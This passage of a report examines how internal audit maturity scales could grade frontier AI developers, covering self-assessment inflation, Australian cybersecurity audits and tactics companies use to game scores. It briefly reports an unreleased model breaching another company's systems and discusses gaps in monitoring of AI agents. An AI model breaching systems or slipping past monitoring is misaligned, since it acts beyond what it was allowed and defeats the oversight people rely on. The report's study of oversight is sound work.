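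Surve and colleagues ran their main trial on an invented robot company, whose documents they wrote themselves. The company met the requirement on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those 143 practices, about a third, reached "High" assurance. Under other reasonable definitions of "High", the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Because they made up the company and chose the thresholds, these percentages are not evidence about real firms. The trial does show that a company can meet almost all of a standard's requirements while having little evidence that its practices work.

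The Cruise case is more informative for grading an AI developer from outside. Investigators, regulators and lawyers had examined the accident and their findings were public, but Surve and colleagues could still answer only 51 of the 159 questions. They marked the other 108 "Not assessed" and left them out of the maturity scores, because missing public evidence does not prove that a practice is missing.

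The software always gives the same result for the same scores, but people assign those scores, and nobody has tested whether two assessors would agree. This is a large gap in the method, and any scale for a frontier developer would have the same gap until somebody ran that test on it.

### An illustrative scale

The scale below is the author's illustration, and no developer or standards body has tested or adopted it. It covers four components. Independence affects whether bad news reaches the board, and access affects whether the auditors have good grounds for what they report. Coverage describes which risks they examine, and follow-up describes whether anything changes afterwards. A full scale would also need a component for staff competence.

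Level 1 is the starting point and needs no proof. To reach a higher level, the developer must meet the requirements of that level and every level below it.

| Component | Level | What the developer has in place | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2 | Reviewers do not build or run the controls they review | Job records for each reviewer over the past year |
| | 3 | The head of audit reports to the board, which approves the audit plan and controls hiring and dismissal | Board minutes; the audit head's account of private meetings with directors |
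| | 4 | The board also sets the auditors' budget and pay, and managers cannot edit findings | Budget requests beside the sums approved; draft reports beside final ones |
| | 5 | An outside body checks all this and reports straight to the board | The outsider's original report; an adverse finding that reached the board intact |
| Access | 2 | Auditors receive policies, procedures and system documents | A log of requests and what arrived |
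| | 3 | Auditors choose whom to interview and read full incident records | Interview notes; incident records that match the security team's own system |
| | 4 | Auditors draw their own samples of logs and test results, and rerun some tests | System records of the auditors' sessions; rerun results beside the originals |
| | 5 | Technical access is permanent and includes unreleased models, and the board rules on refusals | A year of session records; a register of refusals and the board's decisions |
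| Coverage | 2 | Auditors review some safety controls, on request | Finished audit reports |
| | 3 | A yearly plan covers model, system and governance controls for the gravest risks | The plan and finished reports, checked against an inventory of all models, including those in internal use |
| | 4 | The pace of change determines how often auditors return, and certain events trigger a new audit | Audit dates beside the dates of releases, incidents and changes to controls |
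| | 5 | Automated tests run continuously on the fastest-changing controls, and auditors test the tests | Results from faults that auditors planted, including the misses |
| Follow-up | 2 | Every finding has an owner and a deadline | The register of findings |
| | 3 | Auditors retest a fix before anyone closes the finding | Retest papers for a random sample of closed findings |
| | 4 | Serious overdue findings go to the board, which can hold up a release | Minutes; a release that the board delayed, or a rehearsal if no case has arisen |
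| | 5 | Staff look for the same fault elsewhere, and old faults rarely return | Figures on repeat findings; causes of incidents compared with closed findings |

The access component grades the access auditors actually use, because a charter can give them a formal right to see everything while the security team refuses each request. A charter can therefore overstate their access, which is much harder to do with session records.

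Follow-up on audit findings needs the same care. Gomez and colleagues include a sample finding in which the company deleted an incident's logs before anyone could investigate, and they suggest keeping flagged sessions for about 90 days. A manager could close that finding by rewriting the retention policy. An auditor retesting it would request a flagged session from 80 days ago to check whether it had been kept.

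The scale also needs a rule for missing evidence. "Not assessed" is fair where nobody could ask the company, as in the Cruise study. But when a developer refuses an assessor's request for evidence, the assessor should rate the component at the highest level that the remaining evidence supports. Otherwise, a developer with weak evidence would do better to withhold it than to share it.

A developer can set higher target levels for controls whose failure would do more harm, as CEDAR-42001 does. Continuous testing makes sense for a monitor whose settings change weekly, but would be wasted on the rules for board meetings.

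### Scoring an invented developer

Larkfield, a fictional developer, has six internal auditors and rates itself at level 4 on all four components. It lets AI agents write and run code on its own systems. An outside assessor spends a month there and asks for the evidence in the table.

The developer scores **3 for independence**. The head of audit reports to the board's audit committee and meets it privately every quarter. But the chief executive sets the audit budget, and last year cut the auditors' request by a third.

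**Access is rated 3.** The charter entitles the auditors to see all records, and they interview anyone they like. They asked for agent logs nine times last year. The security team refused five requests and answered the other four with extracts it chose itself.

The developer scores 2 on **coverage**. The auditors reviewed agent monitoring, incident response and the committee that approves releases. Nobody audited the tests for dangerous capabilities, which the safety team regards as its own business.

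**Follow-up** is rated 2. The auditors made 24 findings, and managers have closed 20 of them. The auditors retested only five of those fixes. The assessor retests ten of the other fifteen and finds that three of the faults remain.

Larkfield's board also receives a list of serious overdue findings each quarter, which is a level 4 practice. Larkfield gets no credit for this because it has not reached level 3. This case shows why levels should build on one another. The list leaves out every fault that a manager closed too early, so the directors may think they have seen all the serious problems.

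Larkfield might dispute its score for coverage. An outside laboratory tests its models before each release, and some assessors would count that as an audit of the model layer and award a 3. Stricter assessors would not, because an auditor would have to check whether the laboratory's measurements were sound. The table's criterion allows both readings, so two careful assessors could differ by a level until someone writes a clearer one.

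Agents that can run code on Larkfield's systems could do serious damage, so the board might set a target of level 4 for access to the agents' logs. Larkfield could probably reach that level within months by building a clean room. Reaching level 3 for coverage would take longer, because the company would have to find auditors who understand tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What developers disclose about internal audit

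An outsider would have little evidence for placing real developers on such a scale. Stelling and colleagues judged the developers' frameworks as they stood in 2025, and some companies have revised theirs since. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, for its one clause on the subject. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff had followed procedure.

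Anthropic scored 25% for its internal compliance reviews and for promising independent validation of some risk assessments. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, promised "independent internal audits to verify compliance with our policy". This promise is missing from the excerpts that METR collected. Stelling and colleagues give it 10% in one passage and 25% in another, and object that compliance with a policy does not show that the controls work. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each for reviews with no identified auditor. The remaining seven, among them OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero. (The paper also gives the number of zeros as nine, but it names only seven, and the other five companies all have scores.)

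Several frameworks describe other kinds of internal review. In METR's collection, Google DeepMind commits to assessing its adherence to its framework at least once a year. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promises its board a quarterly report on how it is carrying out its policy. NVIDIA describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in product launches. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, though Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. The published passages do not describe anyone who independently tests managers' claims and reports the results to the board.

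On the illustrative scale, Microsoft's clause would be weak evidence of independence and no evidence of the other three components. The fair rating for most of the other companies would be "not assessed". METR cautions that a gap in a published policy does not necessarily mean a company is breaking a rule, since the company may keep separate compliance documents.

The law may make more information available. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. Once a model is on the market, signatories of the EU code must assess at least every twelve months whether they are following their own frameworks. They give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, but the public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the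 risks.

### Standards from older industries

All these criteria come from industries with long experience of audit, and they may not suit a field as young as AI safety. Karnofsky (2024) makes the general case for this worry in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. A nuclear regulator can quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. AI developers face a much wider and vaguer set of risks, many from systems that did not exist when he wrote, so there were no statistics or case studies to learn from. He thinks a mature understanding could take decades.

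In the meantime, Karnofsky wants companies to treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it. He expects that the realistic alternative to vague, preliminary commitments is hardly any risk management. He therefore wants critics to focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. He does not discuss internal audit or maturity models, but his argument also applies to them. A maturity scale could push developers to perfect and document a test that no longer matters. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

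Others draw the opposite lesson from older industries. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that higher stakes usually bring stricter standards, and that developers' frameworks fail to meet even basic ones in several places. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) accepts that AI may pose some unique risks but sees plenty to learn from cybersecurity and finance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that developers' frameworks are agile and specific to frontier AI, but often leave basic matters implicit, such as what counts as a risk and why a threshold is set where it is. It finds that international standards have a settled vocabulary for these matters.

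Karnofsky is right about some components of a scale and much less so about others. A developer can decide that the head of audit should report to the board, or that auditors should retest a fix before a manager closes the finding, without a mature science of AI risk. Stelling and colleagues offer some support for this distinction. They calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion. The result was 75% for governance, against a median of 20%, but only 28% for the analysis and evaluation of risk, against a median of 17%. One explanation they suggest is that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that nobody has finished developing. The figures describe written promises, so they can't show that the governance practices would work at an AI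 developer, but they do show that most of these practices had at least one developer willing to commit to them.

The objection is much stronger for coverage. To assess coverage, auditors have to know which capabilities matter and what a good test for them looks like, and the answers may change within a year. Whoever maintains the scale should expect to rewrite the coverage criteria often, but keep the criteria for independence and follow-up fairly stable.

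When a company revises its framework rapidly, an internal auditor could also ask what the company had learned before each revision and whether the new text reflects it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders without a log of the changes cannot easily tell an improvement from a weakening. Counting revisions, as Karnofsky suggests, would not be enough, because a company that loosened its framework every six months would score highly.

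## Self-assessed scores and what independent checks found

Larkfield, the invented developer, rated itself at level 4 on all four components. An outside assessor then rated two of them at level 3 and two at level 2. This gap could arise without anyone at Larkfield lying. Self-assessment is the cheapest way to get a maturity score, and the people who do the scoring know the work better than any outsider. But they also decide what counts as evidence, and being slightly generous at each step can raise the score by a level or two.

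### How an organisation scores itself

The team first chooses which edition of which scale to use, the period to review and the systems to include. These choices can determine much of the result. If Larkfield's team leaves out the AI agents that researchers run outside the main engineering systems, its monitoring will look more complete than it is.

Next, the team gathers evidence. For each criterion, it should ask what record would exist if the practice had taken place. On the illustrative scale, level 4 for access requires auditors to draw their own samples of logs, so the evidence would be the system's record of their sessions. Larkfield had no such sessions, but it had an audit charter, which a team in a hurry could easily include as evidence instead.

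Scoring should begin at the bottom of the scale and stop at the first level the evidence does not support. Starting at the top is riskier because people who read a description of level 4 tend to compare it with what they intend to do rather than what they have done.

The team then reconciles differences between scorers. IIA Netherlands describes audit departments where several employees complete the Ambition Model separately and discuss the results, and others where managers compare their ratings with those of a group of staff. Suppose Larkfield's head of audit gives access a 4 and the auditor who asked for the logs gives it a 2. They could average the scores and get 3, which happens to be right, but if they check what happened to the auditors' requests for logs, they will also learn what to fix. It helps to write down each person's score before the meeting, since a junior auditor may not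 want to contradict the boss.

The head of audit reports to the board using a chart produced by the Ambition Model's software, but directors can't tell from a chart whether a score of 4 is based on session records or on a charter. They need the main evidence for each score, a list of anything the team couldn't assess, and any disagreement the team couldn't resolve.

### What the auditing standards require

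The Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, require both internal and external assessment of an audit department's quality. Standard 12.1 requires the internal assessment to include continuous monitoring and periodic self-assessments. Standard 8.4 requires an external assessment at least once every five years. IIA Netherlands offers the Ambition Model as a basis for both types of assessment.

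A department can comply without a full external assessment by assessing itself and having a qualified, independent outsider validate the result. This costs less, which matters to small departments, and uses what the auditors know. The drawback is that the outsider starts from the department's own account. A validator who read Larkfield's charter might confirm its score of 4 for access, while one who asked for the session records would not, though both could call their work a validation.

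Five years between external assessments is also a long time at a frontier AI developer. If major releases come about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a developer could release about sixteen models in that time. The interval may be tolerable for checking reporting lines, which change slowly, but it is far too long for checking whether auditors can examine new models. Assessors also judge a department against the auditing profession's standards. They should consider whether the audit plan covers the company's main risks, but may not know enough about dangerous capabilities to tell.

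### What auditors reported about themselves

The profession has surveyed its own maturity on a large scale. In early 2015 the IIA's research foundation ran a worldwide survey for its Common Body of Knowledge (CBOK), and 14,518 people in 166 countries responded. Abdolmohammadi, D’Onza and Sarens, in *Benchmarking Internal Audit Maturity*, took the answers of more than 2,500 chief audit executives to 11 questions and treated them as indicators of maturity. The chief audit executives claimed, among other things:

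| Indicator | Share claiming it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment that looks at the company's risks together | 71% |
| Full or almost full alignment with the company's strategic plan | 55% |
| Audit procedures that are documented and monitored | 54% |
| A structured and documented training programme | 47% |
| Appropriate or extensive use of technology | 39% |
| A well-defined quality programme that includes external review | 34% |

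The respondents were not a random sample. The IIA's national institutes emailed the survey link, which also appeared on websites, in newsletters and on social media. Auditors who follow their professional body were therefore more likely to see it, and they probably work in better departments than those who don't. Nobody can calculate a response rate for a survey distributed this way. Abdolmohammadi and colleagues do not describe checking the answers against documents. They also put questions to nine chief audit executives, all of whom preferred to reply by email.

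The IIA's standards already required a quality programme in 2015, yet of the chief audit executives who said they used all the standards, 16% had no programme or only an ad hoc one, and another 34% were still developing theirs. The survey's wording may explain part of this inconsistency. It asked whether the organisation "uses" the standards, but Abdolmohammadi and colleagues report the use of all the standards as full conformance, which is a stronger claim than some respondents may have meant to make.

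The form of the question also seems to affect the answers. Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest share of departments reporting alignment with strategy, at 70%, but one of the lowest shares with a well-defined quality programme, at 22%. Both figures could be accurate, but the first question asked how far respondents believed their department was aligned, and it is much easier to give a generous answer about a belief than about whether an outside reviewer has visited.

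Abdolmohammadi and colleagues also found that departments using all the standards did better on the other indicators. For example, 65% of them documented and monitored their procedures, compared with 34% of those that did not use the standards. But the same person answered both questions, so a chief audit executive who rated everything generously would help to create the link. A similar doubt applies to their finding that departments scored higher if the company rotated future managers through them. Phil Tarling, a former chairman of the IIA, pointed out that most chief executives had never been internal auditors, and added, "Perhaps we have become a self-fulfilling prophecy".

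On several of the survey's indicators, departments scored higher as they grew to about 300 staff, and lower beyond that. A general tendency to exaggerate would not obviously produce this pattern, so the answers may be of some use for comparing groups of departments. They are weak evidence that any one department deserves its score. Finding out how often such scores are wrong requires checking a set of them against the evidence.

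### Australian agencies and their cybersecurity scores

The Australian government has produced some of the clearest evidence of this kind. Since 2013 it has required its agencies to take four basic measures against cyberattack: allow only approved programs to run, patch applications (install security updates), patch operating systems, and restrict administrator accounts, which can bypass other protections. Until 2018 agencies reported whether they complied. The government then replaced this with a maturity scale.

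The agency grades itself on each measure as Partial, Substantial, Full or Excelled. An online portal uses these grades to suggest one of four maturity levels for cybersecurity as a whole: Ad hoc, Developing, Managing or Embedded. Managing, the mandatory minimum, requires a grade of Full on all four measures. The agency can accept the suggestion or choose a higher or lower level to reflect its own risks, as long as it gives a reason. The head of the agency approves the result, and it goes to a minister and to the Attorney-General's Department, which owns the framework.

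The Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021) tested some of these scores. The auditors chose agencies deliberately, most of them to cover three self-assessed levels, and ended up with two at Managing, two at Developing and three at Ad hoc. They left out the Embedded level, which only two agencies in the whole government had claimed.

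They then tested the controls only where an agency had graded itself Full, which left eight scores to check at three agencies. Six of the eight were accurate.

One of the two failures was at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which had claimed Full on all four measures. The auditors lowered its score for administrators' accounts by two grades, to Partial, because its yearly review did not do enough to ensure that only people who needed the accounts had them. The department agreed to document its approvals better, but it maintained that its process had followed the official guidance and noted that the auditors had not found anyone with more access than their job required. The two sides disagreed about the criterion, because the auditors wanted a process that would reliably prevent excess access, even if none had been found.

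The other was at the Attorney-General's Department, whose score for patching operating systems fell one grade, to Substantial. Some servers received patches late because business units had not agreed on when to take the servers offline, and nobody had assessed the risk of waiting. The department had also decided not to scan its whole network for missing patches, so it could have missed others.

The third agency, the Future Fund Management Agency, kept both its Full grades, although the auditors found that its administrators' accounts could reach the internet, against its own policy. The agency blamed a recent update and fixed the fault during the audit. Other auditors might reasonably have marked it down, so the independent score also involved judgement.

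Two of the three agencies overstated at least one score, but only a quarter of the individual scores were wrong. The auditors were unlikely to find scores that were too low, because they did not test the controls behind any grade below Full.

They did find a simpler mistake. The Attorney-General's Department, which ran the scale, had reported its overall level as Managing, even though it had graded itself only Substantial on two of the four measures. Under the framework's rules, the correct level was Developing.

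### Nobody's job to check

A 2018 audit recommended a programme to verify agencies' scores. In 2021, the Australian National Audit Office found that no such programme existed. The Attorney-General's Department said it lacked the technical skill and considered verification the responsibility of the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. The directorate replied that it was not a regulator or a compliance body.

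The department checked whether the reports were complete and whether the stated reasons justified the chosen level. It made 78 requests for more information in the first year, including two to itself and one to the audit office, and 45 in the second. Reviewers can spot a thin explanation this way, but not a false one that is well written.

The two agencies also planned to offer help to agencies that rated themselves Ad hoc. The auditors pointed out that this could miss agencies that had overstated their level. A wrong score can therefore direct help away from where it is needed, as well as mislead readers.

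In December 2020 the Attorney-General's Department told its audit committee that it had carried out the recommendation on verification by introducing the new maturity scale. The auditors then found that the department still did not verify anyone's scores. Larkfield's assessor found the same fault in its follow-up, where managers had closed findings that nobody had retested.

New South Wales' cybersecurity office was supposed to audit agencies' self-assessments from 2020–21, but the state's auditor-general found that the office had not yet audited any, according to iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*.

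### Later checks

The Australian National Audit Office also looks at cybersecurity scores during its yearly work on government accounts. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reported that five of the 18 agencies in the office's 2021 review claimed the Managing level, but only one had appropriate evidence for it. The other four had no evidence or had evidence that did not support the score. The office had chosen the agencies by their weight in the government's accounts, not on suspicion.

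A year later, two of 19 agencies rated themselves at the "Managing" maturity level and both could support that rating, according to iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*.

| Check | Scores tested | Scores that failed | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of March 2021 | 8 grades of Full, at 3 agencies | 2 | One grade and two grades |
| 2021 accounts review | 5 claims of Managing | 4 | Not reported |
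| 2022 accounts review | 2 claims of Managing | 0 | None |

These numbers are far too small to give a general rate of overstatement. Failure also meant different things in the two assessments. The March auditors tested controls and found them inadequate, whereas an agency in the 2021 review could fail because it had kept poor records of a control that worked. A score without evidence is of little use to a board or regulator in either case, but the two problems need different remedies.

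The Australian government has since changed its scale again, to a compliance-based model. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reports that 92% of agencies were rated effective overall under this model in 2024–25. That figure covers protective security as a whole, so it can't be compared with the older cybersecurity scores. Agencies also assessed themselves, and the government plans to pilot checks on the 2024–25 scores because of what its own report calls "optimism bias", according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

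Britain and the United States have also moved away from relying on self-assessment alone. Britain's GovAssure programme added independent review to government departments' assessments of their own cybersecurity, and the UK's National Audit Office reported on it in January 2025. The US Defense Department is moving some of its contractors from self-assessment to third-party certification through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, after its Inspector General found contractors falling short of the security requirements. CMMC is the closer parallel to AI because the organisations being assessed are private companies that can win or lose contracts.

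### Honest error and inflation

Some firms deliberately misreport their scores. The published findings on Australian agencies include no accusations of this, and much of what the auditors found looks like confusion.

The agencies were using two scales whose owners disagreed about how they fitted together. The Signals Directorate's model for the same cybersecurity measures had three levels. The Attorney-General's Department thought these levels broadly matched Ad hoc, Developing and Managing, while the directorate thought Ad hoc and Developing described an agency's progress towards the directorate's third level. An agency that had completed the second level and barely started on the third would be Developing on the department's reading but might be only Ad hoc on the directorate's.

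The portal's questions were sometimes vague too. For one question, agencies had to grade how thoroughly they had considered 29 further security measures, rather than whether they had adopted any. The Australian National Audit Office could not see how the amount of consideration would contribute to an agency's actual maturity. The scales also kept changing. The directorate's model began in 2017 with five levels and lost the top and bottom ones in 2019. After that, no level described an agency that had done nothing, because the lowest remaining level meant "partly aligned" with the aim of a measure.

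iTnews reports that some agencies also gave themselves low scores despite having met the requirements. They attributed the low scores to their interpretation of the requirements. (The passage it quotes refers to "the mitigation strategy", so these agencies may have underrated a single measure rather than their overall level.) An agency has little reason to understate its score on purpose, except perhaps to support a funding request. In 2018–19, 72% of agencies admitted that they had not fully met the cybersecurity requirements. If exaggeration had been easy and common, many more would presumably have claimed to meet the minimum.

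Honest mistakes can produce a high failure rate when few organisations deserve the top score, so four failures out of five claims do not necessarily show exaggeration. Suppose that ten of 100 agencies meet a requirement, and that one in ten misjudges itself, both among those that meet it and among those that don't. Nine of the ten agencies that meet the requirement claim to do so, and so do nine of the ninety that don't. Half of the 18 claims are false, although no agency deliberately inflated its score. A checker who looks only at the high scores will find the nine false claims but miss the agency that meets the requirement and scored itself too low.

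Inflation should produce a different pattern of errors. If a checker tested high and low scores alike, most of the wrong scores would be too high, and they would probably cluster just above whatever level earned a reward. They should also become rarer once people expect a check. In Australia, claims of Managing fell from five to two in the year after the auditors rejected four of them. Scrutiny may have discouraged inflation, but agencies learning what evidence the auditors wanted would explain the fall equally well. The two reviews also covered different numbers of agencies.

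Honest error and deliberate inflation of scores need different remedies. Clearer criteria and a list of acceptable evidence should reduce honest error, and the Attorney-General's Department was considering such a list. These measures would do much less about a company that wants a high score and knows how to prepare the documentation. Someone has to test that company's controls, preferably without letting it choose which ones.

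### What carries over to AI developers

Cybersecurity is an easy case for self-assessment. The Australian rules gave agencies 48 hours to install patches for the most serious weaknesses, and a computer can usually check whether they did. There is no equally settled standard for judging tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If agencies with such definite rules still scored themselves too high or too low by mistake, developers will probably do so more often, especially on coverage. Scores for independence should be more reliable, because it is fairly easy to check who the head of audit reports to.

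Frontier developers probably also face more pressure to score high than the Australian agencies did. The agencies sent their scores to a minister and another department, and a low score could bring an offer of help. A developer that publishes a low score may worry customers, investors and regulators. The Australian results may therefore understate how much developers would inflate their self-assigned maturity scores, though no comparable check of those scores exists.

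Australia's Auditor-General also has a right of access that assessors of AI developers mostly lack. The Auditor-General works under an Act of Parliament, reports to Parliament and could embarrass even the department that owned the scale, whereas assessors of AI developers mostly need the company's agreement. A developer that expects a poor result can decline the check or limit it to components on which it expects to do well. The scores that are checked may then all hold up, but this would reveal little about the ones the developer withheld.

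Secrecy is less of an obstacle to publishing independent scores than developers might claim. The Signals Directorate warned the Australian National Audit Office that attackers use published information about weaknesses, so the auditors left technical details out of their report and gave them privately to the agency heads. They still published each agency's name, its claimed score and the score they thought it deserved. A developer could likewise let an outside assessor publish both scores without disclosing how its monitoring works.

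Cost is not a good excuse for skipping independent checks either. The March 2021 audit cost 639,385 Australian dollars and covered nine agencies, about 71,000 per agency, though for most of them the auditors only read plans and interviewed staff. Testing a developer's safeguards would need scarcer specialists and would certainly cost more per organisation. But instead of retesting every score, an assessor could draw a few components at random, include some the company had marked low, and publish how many scores were too high, too low or unsupported.

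## How maturity scores are gamed

A company games a maturity score when it raises the score without improving the practice behind it. It seldom has to lie outright. It can influence, in its own favour, what the assessors look at, which documents they receive, how the component scores are combined into a grade, who does the assessing and when the result expires, and it can defend each of these decisions. Some of these tactics have documented cases. For the others, this section uses hypothetical examples involving Larkfield, the invented developer.

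Motives are hard to prove, so the most useful checks catch a wrong score whether someone bent it on purpose or made a mistake.

### Choosing what the assessors see

If Larkfield leaves its researchers' AI agents, which are barely monitored, out of the assessment, it can legitimately earn level 4 for the rest and then announce that "Larkfield's monitoring is at level 4". The assessor has made no mistake, but most readers will think the grade covers the whole company.

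A narrow scope can make a maturity score misleading even when nobody is gaming it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. That was a defensible use of a limited budget, and OpenAI disclosed the gap itself, but a grade for the monitored runs would not have applied to the others. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, so a developer can save a lot of money by monitoring fewer runs.

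To catch a scope chosen to raise the score, assessors need to draw their own sample from a full list of systems. The list should come from a source that the safety team does not control, such as the records of who used the company's computers. The published grade should also state its coverage, for example "level 4, for agents that account for 60% of sessions".

### Writing for the assessor

Larkfield could also spend the month before an assessment writing procedures that nobody follows, then teach its staff to recite them. The assessor would find complete documentation and interviews that match it.

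Assessors can check for gaming by asking for records that staff produced during their normal work before the assessment was announced. Inventing six months of alarm records, with times, names and decisions, is much harder than writing a new procedure for handling alarms. Assessors should also choose whom to interview and ask them to describe the last alarm they handled, because people can memorise a policy more easily than an event that never happened.

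### The dispute over software evaluations

American defence contractors had a strong reason to try both methods. The US Air Force asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which owned the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), for a way to judge contractors. The institute developed "software capability evaluations", and a contractor with a low maturity level could then lose business.

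In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) recalled that 85 yes-or-no questions determined a company's maturity level. They called this an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts. The format also makes the score easier to game. A "yes" earns the same credit whether staff follow the practice every day or it exists mainly on paper, and a bidder that knows the questions can prepare an answer to each.

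Bollinger and McGowan first attacked the evaluations in 1991, arguing that the grading system was unfair and too narrow a basis for judging a software organisation. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on "A Critical Look"*, replied for the institute that the article contained a serious flaw, and pointed to the institute's limits on what its evaluators could base contract awards on. This is a fair defence of the institute's instructions but a less convincing one of the system, because a bidder who believes that the level decides the contract will work on raising its level, whatever the evaluators are told.

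Other critics said contractors distorted the results by giving deliberately vague answers, burying evaluators in detail, putting forward unsuitable sample projects and coaching their staff. Later critics complained that companies had earned high ratings under CMM and its successor, CMMI, on the basis of one small unit, or had in effect bought them from an accommodating appraiser. An assessment can therefore be "too narrow" because it has too few questions or because it covers too little of the company, and adding questions does not fix the second problem.

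The scheme's owners kept the idea of outside evaluation but rebuilt the method. The early evaluations became the prototype for the standard CMMI appraisal. By 2009 even Bollinger and McGowan described CMMI as the best available answer to which constraints important software systems need, though they considered those constraints necessary but not sufficient. Whether companies with higher levels wrote better software is a separate question.

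### Counting plans, and averaging

A team can also score its plans rather than its current practice. Larkfield might decide in June to give its auditors direct access to the agents' logs by December, and immediately award itself level 4 for access. Everyone involved may sincerely expect to finish on time.

A developer can also meet a public target by starting work rather than by producing results. In February 2026 Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals, and promised to grade its own progress. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. About five weeks later Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that it had launched the projects and so achieved the goal. Anthropic did nothing improper. It never claimed the projects had improved security, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. But an assessor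 who counted completed goals would give a developer as much credit for starting the research as for finishing it.

Assessors can avoid this mistake by asking when the practice last took place and how long it has been running. If they are given only a future date, the practice earns no points yet.

Averaging can also inflate a grade. In this hypothetical example, Larkfield's four scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2 have a mean of 2.5, which it could round up to "level 3". If it then added staff competence as a fifth component and scored 4 on it, the mean would rise to 2.8 and the rounding would look reasonable. The scale's owner should therefore fix the components and weights before scoring begins, as well as capping the grade and publishing every component score.

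### Choosing a lenient assessor

Before hiring an assessor, Larkfield could ask three firms whether they would count its outside laboratory's tests as an audit of the model. It could then hire the firm with the most generous answer, and that firm would still be reporting what it believed.

AI developers generally choose their own assessors, but this alone is not evidence of leniency. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticises the limits on their access but considers all four good choices. Publication terms also matter. Apollo Research, one of the four, reports that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

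The best check is to have someone other than the company appoint the assessor. Anthropic did this in part in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in overseeing the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, though Anthropic still selects the candidates. An easier check is to require the company to disclose every assessor it approached and every rating it received, which would reveal whether it had shopped for a favorable rating.

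### MORSECORP and the score that stayed at 104

The clearest documented case of an inaccurate score comes from cybersecurity. MORSECORP held contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to implement every control in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information. Contractors reported their own compliance scores to the Defense Department, on a scale from −203 to 110.

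The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out what happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells the company that its score is actually −142 |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's cybersecurity |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP updates its score |

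The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the consultant found that MORSECORP had implemented only 22% of the controls. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) adds that the score the company eventually filed was higher than the consultant's. The higher score is not suspicious in itself, because the company had had almost eleven months to fix problems.

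MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. It admitted the scores and dates, along with three failings:

- It had used an outside email host from 2018 to 2022 without making sure that the host met the required security standards.
- It had not fully implemented all the controls until February 2023, and the missing ones included some whose absence could have led to serious intrusions or the theft of defence information.
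- Until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems.

The last of these gaps ended in the month the company filed its score. The company may have written the plans just for the filing, but companies also often finish overdue paperwork when a deadline approaches.

The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it had not complied. The company did not admit knowing in January 2021 that its score of 104 was wrong. The facts it did admit show that the score was far too high by the consultant's measure, and that the company left it in place for most of a year after being told. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act to rest on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its own score after receiving a lower one from an outside assessor.

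The Defense Department had the false information for more than two years. The settlement resolved a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000. A rating scheme should not have to depend on somebody suing their employer or business partner. The outside certification in the CMMC programme is one attempt to avoid this.

Two simpler checks would also have helped: an expiry date on the score, and a duty for the company to report any lower outside score within a fixed time. An AI developer's score should also expire after a major new model or a serious incident. A year-old score for model safeguards may describe a model three releases back.

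A company that must report every bad result may stop hiring candid consultants and would then know less about its own weaknesses. A short grace period for repairs would reduce this problem, provided the company had to report both the original score and the improved one.

### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

A company that owns the scale can also rewrite a level it cannot reach. The owners of a standard are usually separate from the companies it applies to. Revisions of the CMM, for example, needed approval from an advisory board of 14 senior professionals. But AI developers write and revise their own safety frameworks, and report on how well they follow them.

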